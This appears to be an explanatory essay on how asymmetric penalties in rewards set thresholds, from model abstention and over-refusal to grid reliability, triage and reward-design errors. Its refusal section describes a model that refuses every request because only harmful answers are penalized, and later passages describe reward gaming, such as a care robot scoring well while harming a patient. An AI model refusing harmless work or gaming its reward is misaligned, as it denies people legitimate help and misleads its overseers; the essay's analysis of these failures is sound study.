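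Suppose a model faces 300 questions and has a 95% chance of answering each of the first hundred correctly, 60% for each of the second hundred and 20% for each of the third. If it answers everything, it gets 175 right and 125 wrong on average. With a threshold of 0.5, it should skip the third group, for 155 right and 45 wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it should answer only the first group, for 95 right and 5 wrong. The higher threshold prevents 40 more errors but loses 60 right answers.

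This assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. If it can't, it has to treat all 300 questions alike. At a threshold of 0.5, it then does best by answering everything, for a net score of 50. At 0.9, it does best by answering nothing, because answering everything would score −950. The second outcome resembles the service that holds no capacity because giving up incurs the smallest penalty.

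Training can also get stuck with the model always abstaining. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt abstains, all the rewards are 0 and the question provides no training signal, even if the model could now answer it.

Yamin and colleagues offer evidence that models can learn a threshold of this kind, though their models were trained to imitate worked examples and received no reward. After training with step-by-step calculations, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the problem had a familiar form. The models did less well when the payoffs were described in unfamiliar ways. On the least familiar descriptions, three models did worse than they had when prompted to reason before training. Training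 also taught the models when not to decide. Before training, models answering directly correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing from a problem in only 11 to 43% of cases. Afterwards, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

### Refusing too much

Refusing a request is similar to abstaining, except that the risk is harm instead of error. Refusing a harmless request is under-action, and complying with a harmful one is over-action. If the penalty is 50 for complying with a harmful request and 1 for refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse any request with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being harmful.

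If the reward penalizes only harmful answers, refusing is never penalized and the threshold for refusing falls to zero. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a model that refuses all 1,000 gets a perfect score while turning away 990 harmless requests. How often a trained model refuses harmless requests depends on what else the reward contains and how well the model can recognise harm.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a filter that blocks an input when its risk score reaches a threshold. Letting a harmful message through is a critical failure, and blocking harmless ones is over-refusal. The paper's risk measure covers only the inputs the filter lets through. A designer who limited only that measure could meet the limit by blocking almost everything, so over-refusal needs a separate measure.

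### Stopping too soon

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. For these models, under-action means stopping before the problem is solved, and over-action means reasoning for longer than necessary. Penalizing only long reasoning encourages a model to stop too early on hard questions.

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train a controller, a small language model that guides a separate, frozen reasoning model step by step and decides when to stop. A correct answer earns 1, minus half the fraction by which the reasoning exceeds its token budget, with no penalty for finishing under budget. A wrong answer loses half the fraction by which the reasoning exceeds or falls short of the budget.

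Suppose the controller has used 40% of its budget on an unsolved question, and finishing would put it 50% over budget. Continuing earns 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Without the penalty for stopping early, giving up earns 0, so continuing is better only if the chance of success is above 25%. With the penalty, giving up earns −0.3, so continuing is always better.

Xia and colleagues trained one controller with the penalty for stopping early and one without it, then tested both on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

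| Token budget | Correct, with the penalty | Tokens used | Correct, without it | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 29.3% | 3,366 | 31.3% | 3,033 |
| 4,998 | 42.7% | 5,451 | 38.0% | 4,549 |
| 7,498 | 51.3% | 6,711 | 42.7% | 5,463 |
| 9,997 | 60.0% | 8,200 | 46.7% | 5,550 |
| 12,497 | 58.0% | 10,012 | 42.0% | 5,814 |

Without the penalty, the controller used fewer than 6,000 tokens however large the budget was. This hardly affected accuracy when the budget was tight, but lowered it by 13 percentage points at 9,997 tokens. The two versions differ only in this part of the reward, so the comparison is good evidence that the one-sided penalty caused the early stopping, at least for this exam and reasoning model.

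Too much reasoning was also a problem. Without a controller, the same reasoning model used 13,031 tokens on average and got only 51.3% right. But the budget has to suit the task. On an easier set of problems, a budget of 1,580 tokens reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 85.2%, even with penalties on both sides.

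## When is a lopsided penalty the right specification?

A reward that weighs missing and spare units equally is right only if the two really cost the same, so it is not a neutral default. Suppose the *true ratio* in the running example, the penalty ratio that the real costs justify, is 9. A policy that holds 100 units, the average need, then holds too few and incurs more than twice the penalty of one that holds 126.

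Whether an asymmetric penalty is sound depends on how it was derived. The penalties for shortage and excess should reflect real losses to everyone affected, measured on the same scale. The shortage penalty should grow at the same rate as the harm it represents, uncertainty should be counted only once, and someone accountable should have chosen the ratio. Many real penalties fail at least one of these tests, so it helps to know how much is lost when the ratio is wrong.

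### The cost of a wrong ratio

The true ratio is 9 throughout the table below, but the designer writes a different ratio into the reward, and training produces the best policy for that reward. The long-tailed demand is the exponential demand described earlier.

| Ratio in the reward | Capacity, normal demand | Average true penalty | Capacity, long-tailed demand | Average true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
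| 1 | 100 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| 1.8 | 107 | 56 | 101 | 72 |
| 9 | 126 | 35 | 126 | 46 |
| 45 | 140 | 42 | 157 | 61 |
| 99 | 147 | 47 | 172 | 74 |

With normal demand, setting the ratio too high does much less harm than setting it too low. A ratio five times too low adds 21 to the hourly penalty, while one five times too high adds 7. The designer would have to set a ratio of about 30,000 before the policy did as badly as one that ignored the asymmetry. An unneeded unit adds at most 1 an hour to the penalty, whereas a unit that is missing when needed adds 9.

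This argument is weaker when demand has a long tail, because the same mistake leads to much more idle capacity. A ratio of 99 adds 28 to the penalty instead of 12, and a ratio of about 290 is already as bad as a ratio of 1.

When the error is small, it hardly matters whether the ratio is too high or too low. With normal demand, halving the ratio from 9 to 4.5 adds about 3 an hour to the penalty, and doubling it to 18 adds about 2. A designer with a decent estimate therefore gains little by deliberately overstating it. The argument for overstating also holds only if spare units cost less than missing ones. If they cost the same, overstating the ratio by a given factor would be exactly as bad as understating it by the same factor. For the newspaper seller, whose true ratio is 0.4, understating it is safer.

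Trauma care has this kind of asymmetry. Ambulance crews decide which injured people need a specialist trauma centre. Sending too few (under-triage) can lead to deaths, while sending too many (over-triage) mostly wastes money and staff time. The American College of Surgeons has traditionally accepted over-triage of 25 to 35% to keep under-triage below 5%. Dividing one rate by the other doesn't give the penalty ratio, because the rates are shares of different groups. If 100 of 1,000 injured people need the centre, 5% under-triage misses 5 of them, while 30% over-triage sends 270 of the other 900 unnecessarily. The penalty ratio depends on how many *more* needless trips it would take to catch one more seriously injured person, and 270 to 5 is only an average. Over-triage can also harm patients when the centre is full, as it might be after a train crash, because people with minor injuries then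 occupy surgeons whom others need urgently.

Designers are usually unsure of the true ratio between the penalties for missing and spare units. If no better information will arrive in time, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average penalty weights, because the expected penalty is linear in those weights. Suppose a spare unit has a weight of 1 and a missing unit is equally likely to have a weight of 1 or 81. The average weight for a missing unit is 41, which gives an optimum of about 140 units, compared with 126 for the geometric mean of 9. Using the average therefore already errs high relative to the geometric mean, and adding a further safety factor would count the same uncertainty twice.

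### When one firm pays for both errors

The scale is least controversial when a single firm bears both costs in money. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained an ordering policy for a large online retailer, using cash flow (sales revenue minus purchase costs) as the reward. This reward has no separate shortage penalty, but prices and discounting still create an asymmetry. Suppose an item costs 10 and sells for 15, orders arrive immediately, and the discount factor is 0.99 a week. A missed sale loses a profit of 5. An unsold unit can be sold later, so buying it a week too early costs only 1% of 10, or 0.1. The effective penalty ratio is therefore 50.

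*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) reported three real-world tests of policies trained on this kind of reward. Each ran for several months on thousands of products and compared a learned policy with the retailer's existing order-up-to rule. In the first, the policy of Madeka and colleagues held 15.2% less stock, with no significant effect reported on reward or sales. The other two tested a newer policy, trained in a simulator that allowed for late and partial deliveries. In one, it held 11.1% more stock, sold 3.4% more and earned 3.5% more reward. In the other, those increases were 3.3%, 1.8% and 2.7%.

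The extra stock in the last two tests came with extra profit, measured at the retailer's own prices. An auditor who looked only at stock levels would have judged the two more profitable policies wasteful. But the tests don't show that the old rule simply held too little stock, since the first policy held even less without a reported loss. Timing probably explains part of the gain. In the second test, stock rose even though the policy ordered 7.2% less, and for the third, the team had chosen a policy that simulations suggested would hold about as much stock as the old rule.

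Cash flow works as a scale here because most of an order's effects show up in the retailer's accounts. It leaves out the value of customers who find an item sold out and never return, which Alibaba found hard to estimate.

### When someone else waits

When an outsourced call centre has too few agents, callers wait longer, but the contractor decides how many agents to schedule and its client pays for the service. Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, describe a widely used contract under which the centre must answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds or pay a penalty. Spare staff are expensive because wages make up 60 to 70% of a call centre's operating budget, though managers can recover some of the value by sending idle agents to meetings or training.

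Managers under such contracts aim above the target on purpose. Bastianin and colleagues quote an example from stock management, in which a manager who has to fill 95% of demand to avoid a penalty plans for 97%. This is sensible because performance varies randomly, and a manager whose average performance only just met the target would miss it in roughly half of all periods.

The penalty is a real cost to the contractor, which employs extra staff as an intended margin against missing the target. But the penalty only roughly measures the time callers lose. A 21-second wait counts as the same failure as a 20-minute wait, and once the contractor is certain to miss the target for the month, longer queues don't increase a fixed penalty. The staffing level is right for everyone only if the client set the penalty to match the harm that delays cause its customers and itself, and two firms bargaining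 over a contract have little reason to choose that amount.

Bastianin and colleagues designed their own pay scheme, with a milder asymmetry, to compare forecasting methods in monetary terms. A manager earns a bonus of 10 euros for staffing within 5% of the ideal number. The manager loses 5 euros for being 10 to 20% short, 2.50 euros for the same excess, and 10 euros for missing by more than 20% in either direction. The scheme favours a modest surplus over a modest shortage but still penalises a large surplus heavily, which fits research they cite finding that extreme overstaffing and extreme understaffing both harm an organisation.

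### What is an hour of electricity worth?

Electricity planners have put more work into pricing shortages than almost anyone else. Their measure is the *value of lost load*, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour that the system fails to supply. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) surveyed customers of the grid that serves most of Texas. It asked households what they would pay to avoid an outage and businesses what an outage would cost them. These are some of the results, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

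| Length of outage | Homes | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,964 | 666,907 | 22,721 | 35,685 |
| 4 hours | 2,039 | 253,454 | 8,064 | 13,340 |
| 16 hours | 1,091 | 239,280 | 9,463 | 13,581 |

ERCOT, the grid's operator, recommended a planning value of about 35,000 dollars, up from an interim value of 25,000. That average is suitable if an outage hits all customers in proportion to the electricity they use. If operators cut off only homes, it overstates the harm about ninefold. Some very large customers connect directly to the transmission network and seldom lose supply to the same extent. Leaving them out raises the one-hour value to 61,394 dollars. The right price therefore depends on who would lose power. The estimates are also uncertain because only 3 to 7% of the households Brattle invited completed the survey.

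The figure for small businesses is enormous mostly because it is measured per megawatt-hour. Their loss per outage is moderate, but they use little electricity. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found a similar effect with the seasons. Customers minded a winter power cut more than a summer one, yet the winter value per megawatt-hour was lower because people use more electricity in winter. The lower figure can be right for pricing a given shortfall in megawatt-hours, but it doesn't show that people care less about losing power in winter.

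A single price also ignores that the average cost per hour falls as an outage gets longer. At Brattle's values, losing one megawatt for an hour costs about 36,000 dollars and losing it for 16 hours costs about 217,000. At a flat price of 35,000 dollars per megawatt-hour, the penalty for the longer outage would be 560,000, so a policy trained with that price would spend too much on preventing long outages compared with short ones.

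The right penalty also depends on the size of the shortfall. According to the UK government's *Annex C*, which explains how Britain set its reliability standard, operators who run short first lower the voltage, ask generators for their maximum output and draw emergency supplies from neighbouring countries. They disconnect customers only if those measures are not enough, so the first missing megawatts do little damage. For this reason, the Panel of Technical Experts, a group of independent advisers to the British government, recommended in its *PTE 2015 ECR Report* (2015) replacing the single value with a series of increasingly costly actions. In a reward, that would mean a low penalty for small shortages and a much higher one for shortages that lead to disconnections.

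ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, reported in *Security of EU electricity supply* (2024) that the choice of estimation method alone can change the value of lost load fivefold. The table of wrong ratios shows the effect of a fivefold error in the rows for 1.8 and 45. With normal demand, the average penalty rises from 35 to 56 at a ratio of 1.8 and to 42 at a ratio of 45. Both increases are significant, but the policy still does better than one that treats the two errors as equal.

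### Who chose the ratio?

Britain's reliability standard comes from comparing the value of lost load with the cost of new backup plants. Each extra megawatt of reliable backup supplies a megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage, so it is worth building as long as the value of lost load multiplied by the yearly hours of shortage exceeds its yearly cost. *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* (2014) set the standard at three hours of expected shortage a year. At NERA's estimate of 23,271 pounds per megawatt-hour, three hours would justify paying about 70,000 pounds a year for a megawatt of backup.

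The three-hour standard implies a penalty ratio of about 2,900, because three hours is about 0.034% of a year and a policy that accepts shortages that rarely is optimal at that ratio. Elia's *Adequacy & Flexibility Study 2026-2036* (2024), from the Belgian grid operator, lists national standards that ranged in 2023 from 0.99 hours in Sweden to 15 in Czechia, which correspond to ratios of about 8,800 and 580. Countries can have good reasons to set different standards, since their customers and plant costs differ, but ACER's *Evaluation of responses* (2026) attributes some of the variation in the national estimates to countries applying the common method inconsistently.

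Decision-makers can also depart from the ratio they have adopted. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) reported that since 2014 the British system operator and the responsible minister had preferred "a much higher level of security" than the legal standard when setting targets for buying capacity. The *implied ratio*, the penalty ratio under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, is therefore higher than the one in law. For example, if the purchased capacity cut expected shortages to 0.3 hours a year, the implied ratio would be about 29,000.

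The officials may have been right to want more security. The law allows them some discretion, and a blackout does political damage that a customer survey does not capture. But customers pay for the extra capacity, and they can't challenge a ratio that nobody has published. The panel has no authority to say what the standard should be, so it asked the government to consider changing or reinterpreting it. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) repeated the request after the system operator made an ad hoc adjustment to keep reliability at the previous year's level. A designer who trained a policy on these past decisions would build the unpublished ratio into the policy.

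### Counting uncertainty once

Several people may each add a margin for the same uncertainty. Suppose a forecasting team knows that shortages are expensive and passes on the 0.9 quantile of demand, 126 units, as its forecast. A scheduling policy with a penalty ratio of 9 treats this forecast as the average and adds its own margin of about 26 units. The service ends up with about 151 units and an average penalty of 52, compared with 35 if the margin were added only once. That many units would be optimal at a penalty ratio of about 190, although both teams used a ratio of 9.

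The remedy is to keep the forecast unbiased and apply the penalty only once. The forecast should then describe the spread of demand as well as its average. When Bastianin and colleagues compared forecasts of daily calls to an Italian energy company, the best single models generally also predicted how much call volume would vary.

Sometimes nobody knows the spread well enough to calculate an expected cost. A worst-case rule avoids the problem by choosing the capacity that would cost least if demand behaved as badly as the known facts allow. Scarf solved one version in 1958, in which the planner knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. For a penalty ratio $r$, the best capacity is

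$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{r} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\right).$$

At a ratio of 9, this gives 127 units, almost the same as the 126 for normal demand. At a ratio of 99, it gives 198 instead of 147, because demand with the same mean and standard deviation could include rare but very large peaks.

If the planner knows only a range, the rule sets capacity so that the worst shortage and the worst surplus carry equal penalties. With demand between 60 and 140 and a ratio of 9, the answer is 132 units. The worst shortage is then 8 units and the worst surplus 72, each with a penalty of 72. Widening the range to between 40 and 160 raises the capacity to 148. The width of the range influences the margin as strongly as the penalty ratio does, so it needs equally good justification. A designer who adopts a worst-case rule and also raises the ratio to be safe has again counted the uncertainty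 twice.

*Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* (Feng, Manshadi and colleagues, 2025) extends the range rule to hiring for Amazon's delivery stations. As the working day approaches, the predicted range of demand narrows but fewer workers remain available. In the simplest version of the method, the planner fixes a maximum surplus and hires as early as possible, while keeping the number of workers hired from exceeding the bottom of the current range by more than that surplus. Feng and colleagues proved that, with the right maximum, no other method has a lower worst-case cost. In simulations, their methods also cost less than common rules that rely on an estimated distribution of demand.

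Protecting against the worst case can raise staffing costs. In *Integrated Home Care Staffing and Capacity Planning*, Wang, Shehadeh and colleagues (2022) worked with a Beijing home-care company whose records fitted several quite different demand distributions, and used simulations to compare two staffing rules. One rule minimized expected cost under an assumed distribution, and the other minimized the worst expected cost over all distributions with given means and ranges. When the penalty for understaffing was at most five times the penalty for overstaffing, the two rules led to hiring about the same number of carers. Above that ratio, the worst-case rule led to hiring more.

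At a ratio of 10, with all assignments fixed in advance, the worst-case rule had a higher total cost than the expected-cost plan when demand followed the assumed distribution. When demand followed a different distribution, the rule had lower combined costs of over- and understaffing at every level of variability tested. In the most variable setting, the actual cost of the expected-cost plan could be more than double its predicted cost. The worst-case rule is worth its extra wages when planners have good reason to distrust their demand model. When they have years of stable records, expected-cost weights are the better choice.

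### Harm done and harm not prevented

Most of these examples treat doing too little as the worse error. Under the old medical principle of "do no harm", however, causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so the heavier penalty falls on acting. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) works out what this implies for a rule that decides whom to treat.

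They let $u_g$ be the gain from treating a patient who would die without treatment and live with it, and $u_l$ the loss from treating one who would live without treatment and die with it. For a group of similar patients, $\tau$ is the treatment's net effect on the survival rate and $e$ is the share of patients it kills. If the treatment has no other cost, the best rule is to treat when

$$\tau \ge \frac{u_l - u_g}{u_g}\,e.$$

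With equal weights, the right side is zero and the doctor should treat whenever the treatment saves more people than it kills. If it saves 10 patients in 100 and kills 6, $\tau$ is 0.04 and the doctor should treat. If causing a death counts twice as much as failing to prevent one, the threshold rises to 0.06 and the doctor should not treat. Giving more weight to preventable deaths lowers the threshold below zero, which can justify a treatment that kills more people than it saves.

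People who weigh causing harm more heavily than failing to prevent it can argue that the person who acts is responsible for the result, and that patients trust doctors not to injure them. But patients who don't know whether a treatment would save or kill them have the best chance of survival if both kinds of death count equally. Surveys and market prices can't settle this disagreement, because the deaths on both sides are equally real and people disagree about who is responsible for them.

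Unequal weights also create a practical problem, because even a perfect trial can't reveal $e$. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Suppose 70% of patients survive with the treatment and 66% without it. Out of every 100 patients, the treatment might save 4 and kill none, or it might save 34 and kill 30. With equal weights, the net gain is 4 either way. If causing a death counts double, the treatment is worth 4 in the first case and −26 in the second.

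Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a benchmark. When causing harm has the larger weight, using a policy of never treating as the benchmark produces a very cautious rule, which can withhold treatment from many patients whom a fully informed doctor would treat. The rule is less cautious if the benchmark is that doctor's decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a diagnostic tube inserted into the heart. On average, the procedure appeared to raise the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, assuming the recorded characteristics account for how doctors chose whom to test. They then varied the weight on causing a death from half to twice the weight on failing to prevent one.

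A rule that tested almost nobody could fail to help up to 25% of patients, and one that tested almost everyone could harm up to 30%. The equal-weight rule could fail to help up to about 18% and harm up to about 6%, and it had a lower expected death rate than either extreme. A hospital that moved far from equal weights in either direction would therefore accept more expected deaths for the sake of a moral principle, and it should say so.

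## When does the asymmetry become a hidden distortion?

A hospital that gives extra weight to the deaths it causes does so by choice, but the penalty ratio in a reward often moves away from the true ratio without anyone deciding that it should. A designer adjusts a weight until training works, forgets to remove a bonus meant only as a hint, or relies on a forecast that already includes a margin. Each step can seem reasonable at the time, and the resulting spare capacity looks the same to the operator as spare capacity that somebody chose.

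### Weights tuned until training works

Designers mostly find their weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). All eight research teams that told Knox, Allievi and colleagues how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars had also used trial and error (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

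The behaviour a designer observes depends on the training method as well as the reward. Suppose exploration noise adds 10 units to the capacity in the running example, so that a policy trained at a ratio of 9 holds 136 units. A designer who finds this wasteful lowers the ratio until the policy holds 126, which happens at a ratio of about 4.5. The policy now holds the right capacity, but the reward no longer reflects the operator's costs. If a colleague later switches to a training method without the noise and keeps the reward, capacity falls to 118 units and the average penalty rises from 35 to 38. The loss is small, but anyone who reads the reward will assume that 4.5 is the operator's view of the costs.

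Booth and colleagues call this overfitting a reward, and they found a lot of it. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another, where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The real goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. They trained a Q-learning agent on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agent then met that goal. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). With one reward, the agent avoided hunger for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps at 0.8 and for about 13,000 at 0.99.

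They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted it, in that one of their own earlier rewards did much better with at least one standard algorithm. For 53% of all participants, the final reward had a more basic flaw, because even a perfect learner using it would have failed the task when food and water were far apart.

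The usual cause was that people rated how good each situation was, although an agent maximizes the *sum* of its rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 points a step for being hungry but not thirsty, as a halfway stage. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer of a capacity reward can easily reason the same way, giving a shortage −1 because it is the worst outcome and idle servers −0.1 because they are slightly bad. This sets a penalty ratio of 10 that the designer never estimated.

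Tuning can make the penalty for the more serious error too small as well as too large. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The crash earned more under seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate totals. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.) Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would earn more by driving than by staying parked. Collision penalties may be this low because an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. A designer who sees this may lower the penalty until the car drives, then fail to raise it once the car has learned to steer.

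More recent work suggests that people still find weights hard to set. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The participants watched pairs of video clips, knew which clip an expert preferred, and could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The size of the gain is very uncertain with so few people, but both groups needed many adjustments, averaging 44 with the score and 50 without it.

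Language models can now write a reward as code, receive a report on the policy it produced and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems and found that later rounds mainly adjust coefficients, as human designers do. It also tested 30 features, and only four clearly helped. In simulated walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least three quarters of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Automation speeds up the search for weights, but the search still stops when a score looks good, whether or not the weights match any real cost.

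### Leftover hints, caps and rescaling

Designers add terms to speed up learning, and these hints often stay in the reward. Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars. Of the eight papers they examined closely, none explicitly separated the hints from the real objective or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy. One reward penalized changing lanes, which is usually reasonable but not when a car in the next lane starts to swerve. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of participants added hints even though every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

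In the running example, a designer might add a bonus of 0.5 for each spare unit to keep an untrained policy from constantly running short. If the bonus stays in, the net penalty for a spare unit falls from 1 to 0.5. This doubles the penalty ratio to 18 and raises the best capacity from 126 to 132 units, although the file still lists penalties of 9 and 1.

Counting the same harm twice has a similar effect. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car counts twice. For a cloud service, one engineer might set a penalty of 9 for each missing unit, and another might add the refund the company pays the affected customers. If the 9 already included the refund, the ratio is now too high. A term can also lower the ratio. In the task-offloading study by Golla and colleagues, the on-time bonus reduced an intended ratio of 5 to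 3.7.

Engineers sometimes cap extreme rewards because they make training unstable, but the cap weakens the larger penalty. Suppose the code limits the penalty in any hour to 100. A shortage of 12 units then incurs a penalty of 100 instead of 108, and a shortage of 40 units incurs the same 100. The best capacity falls from 126 units to 121, which would be right for a penalty ratio of about 5.7. With a limit of 30, it falls to 109, which would be right for a ratio of only 2. The limit of 100 rarely affects the penalty for spare units, so almost all of its effect is on the shortages that the larger penalty was meant to prevent.

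Rescaling can have the opposite effect. Multiplying the whole reward by a constant is harmless, but some code divides each part by its own standard deviation to put the parts on a common scale. At 126 units, the hourly number of missing units has a standard deviation of about 3.9, and the hourly number of spare units has a standard deviation of about 18.3. If the code divides both counts by these figures and then applies weights of 9 and 1, the effective ratio is about 43 and the best capacity is 140 units. Shortages are rarer at 140 units, so their standard deviation shrinks, and the ratio rises to about 117 when the code next updates its figures.

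*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) describes a policy whose training ratio differs from the stated one. The policy sets capacity for running generative AI models, with a stated penalty of 2 for each missing unit and 1 for each spare one. During training, however, Chen and colleagues multiply the shortage penalty by a factor that grows with each consecutive shortage, to help the policy recover from a run of them. If that factor reached 3, the policy would be learning at a ratio of 6 to 1, although they score the results at 2 to 1. An engineer who copied the reward and read only the stated penalties could easily miss the multiplier.

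The same study limits demand to the range seen in its training data. It treats any higher demand in the test period as equal to the training maximum, so a policy running at full capacity can never fall short in the simulation. The AI workload lasted only 23 hours, with the first 60% used for training, and its peak was more than five times its mean. A later peak could therefore well exceed the training maximum, and the simulator would then understate the shortage.

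### Prices that go out of date

A correct penalty ratio can become wrong when prices change. Suppose the cost of a spare unit triples from 1 to 3 while a missing unit still costs 9. The true ratio is now 3, and the best capacity is 113 units. A policy that still holds 126 has an average cost of 88 an hour, compared with 76 at the new optimum. Its shortage rate stays at 10%, so an operator who watches only the quality of service will not notice the problem. If the spare unit had become cheaper, the policy would hold too little.

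There are some documented cases of regulators using outdated numbers. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency sometimes used emissions figures from before factories had installed cleaner equipment. It also assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, though the average dye lasts less than a third of that. In the late 1970s it prioritized benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant based on estimates about five times higher than its final ones. These errors are in the estimated risk, not in a penalty weight, but they distort decisions in the same way because the agency compares the risk with the cost of reducing it.

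### Costs that come later or fall on others

A reward that leaves out a cost treats it as zero. Often, someone other than the operator bears that cost. Knox and colleagues list people whom a driving reward should consider, including pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and whoever maintains the roads, and note that common safety statistics cover only distance travelled and a count of one kind of mishap. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's standard reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored badly on a separate measure, based on patients' preferences, that counted the harm.

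Too much caution can also do little harm to the decision-maker and a lot to others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration puts too much emphasis on the harm from drugs it approves and too little on the harm from keeping useful drugs off the market. The agency's wish to avoid blame makes this worse. If an approved drug injures people, people know who approved it, but a patient who dies waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed. A cloud engineer faces a milder version of this problem, because an outage leads to an investigation, while idle servers appear only as part of a large bill that another department pays.

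False alarms are the standard example of a delayed harm. Designers of warning systems usually have good reason to accept many of them. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a needless warning, the system should warn whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 10%, and nine in ten warnings issued at that threshold will be false. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't show that the penalty ratio is wrong.

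The calculation changes if false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted, but did not measure, a similar effect among officials: once they know that risk estimates are inflated, some will discount them and rely more on short-term political pressure or on what an industry can afford. If each false alarm does as much damage to later responses as it does immediately, its total harm doubles, the ratio falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold for a warning rises from 10% to 18%. If people respond to the next warning just as readily, the threshold should stay at 10%, and a designer who raised it to protect their trust would miss real emergencies for no benefit.

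Discounting can also go wrong when it is accurate. Suppose a scheduler learns that the forecasts it receives are always 26 units too high and subtracts 26 from each one. This works until the forecasters correct their bias. The scheduler then reduces an unbiased forecast of 100 to 74, adds its own margin of 26 and holds 100 units, so the average penalty rises from 35 to 80.

### Two margins for the same uncertainty

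When the forecaster and the scheduler each added a margin of 26 units, the resulting ratio was unintended, even though every stated number was correct. The scheduler's policy treats the forecaster's 90th percentile as the median, so it ends up holding 151 units. That is 2.56 standard deviations above the true median, and demand exceeds it in about 0.5% of hours.

The table shows what happens if a third person, such as a manager who approves the budget, does the same again.

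| Margins added | Capacity | Shortage rate | Implied ratio | Average penalty | Above the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 10% | 9 | 35 | 0% |
| 2 | 151 | 0.5% | 190 | 52 | 47% |
| 3 | 177 | 0.006% | 16,500 | 77 | 119% |

Capacity rises by the same amount each time, but the implied ratio rises steeply because very high demand is rare under a normal distribution. With the long-tailed demand described earlier, two margins lead to almost the same capacity, 152 units, but the implied ratio is only about 36 and the average penalty is 25% above the minimum. A large implied ratio can be partly due to the distribution the analyst assumed, so the increase in average penalty is the safer measure of the damage.

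The mistake happens in the handover. The forecaster meant the 90th percentile as "a level we will probably stay below", but the scheduler read it as "a level we are as likely to exceed as not". A colleague who checked either person's work alone would not find the mistake, because the 90th percentile and the ratio of 9 are each defensible on their own.

### Do cautious estimates hide value judgements?

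Nichols and Zeckhauser saw the same fault in the way American agencies assessed cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1986 guidelines called for a "plausible upper bound" on a chemical's risk instead of a best estimate. Scientists reached this bound by taking the cautious option at many steps. They might assume that a factory runs at full capacity, that someone spends a lifetime at the most polluted spot outside it, and that humans are as sensitive as the most sensitive animal tested. Converting doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight raised the estimate about 13-fold, and experiments gave little basis for choosing between the two methods.

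The effects multiply, so if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the scientist uses twice the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts considered two options at each of three steps and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Their main objection is that officials should decide how far to err on the side of safety, and defend that choice in public, because it is a question of values. When scientists have already made the choice, step by step, officials receive a number that looks like a fact, and some will then add a margin of their own. The Mercatus Center (2012) made the same complaint 26 years later, that federal risk assessments still contained policy choices that science can inform but not settle.

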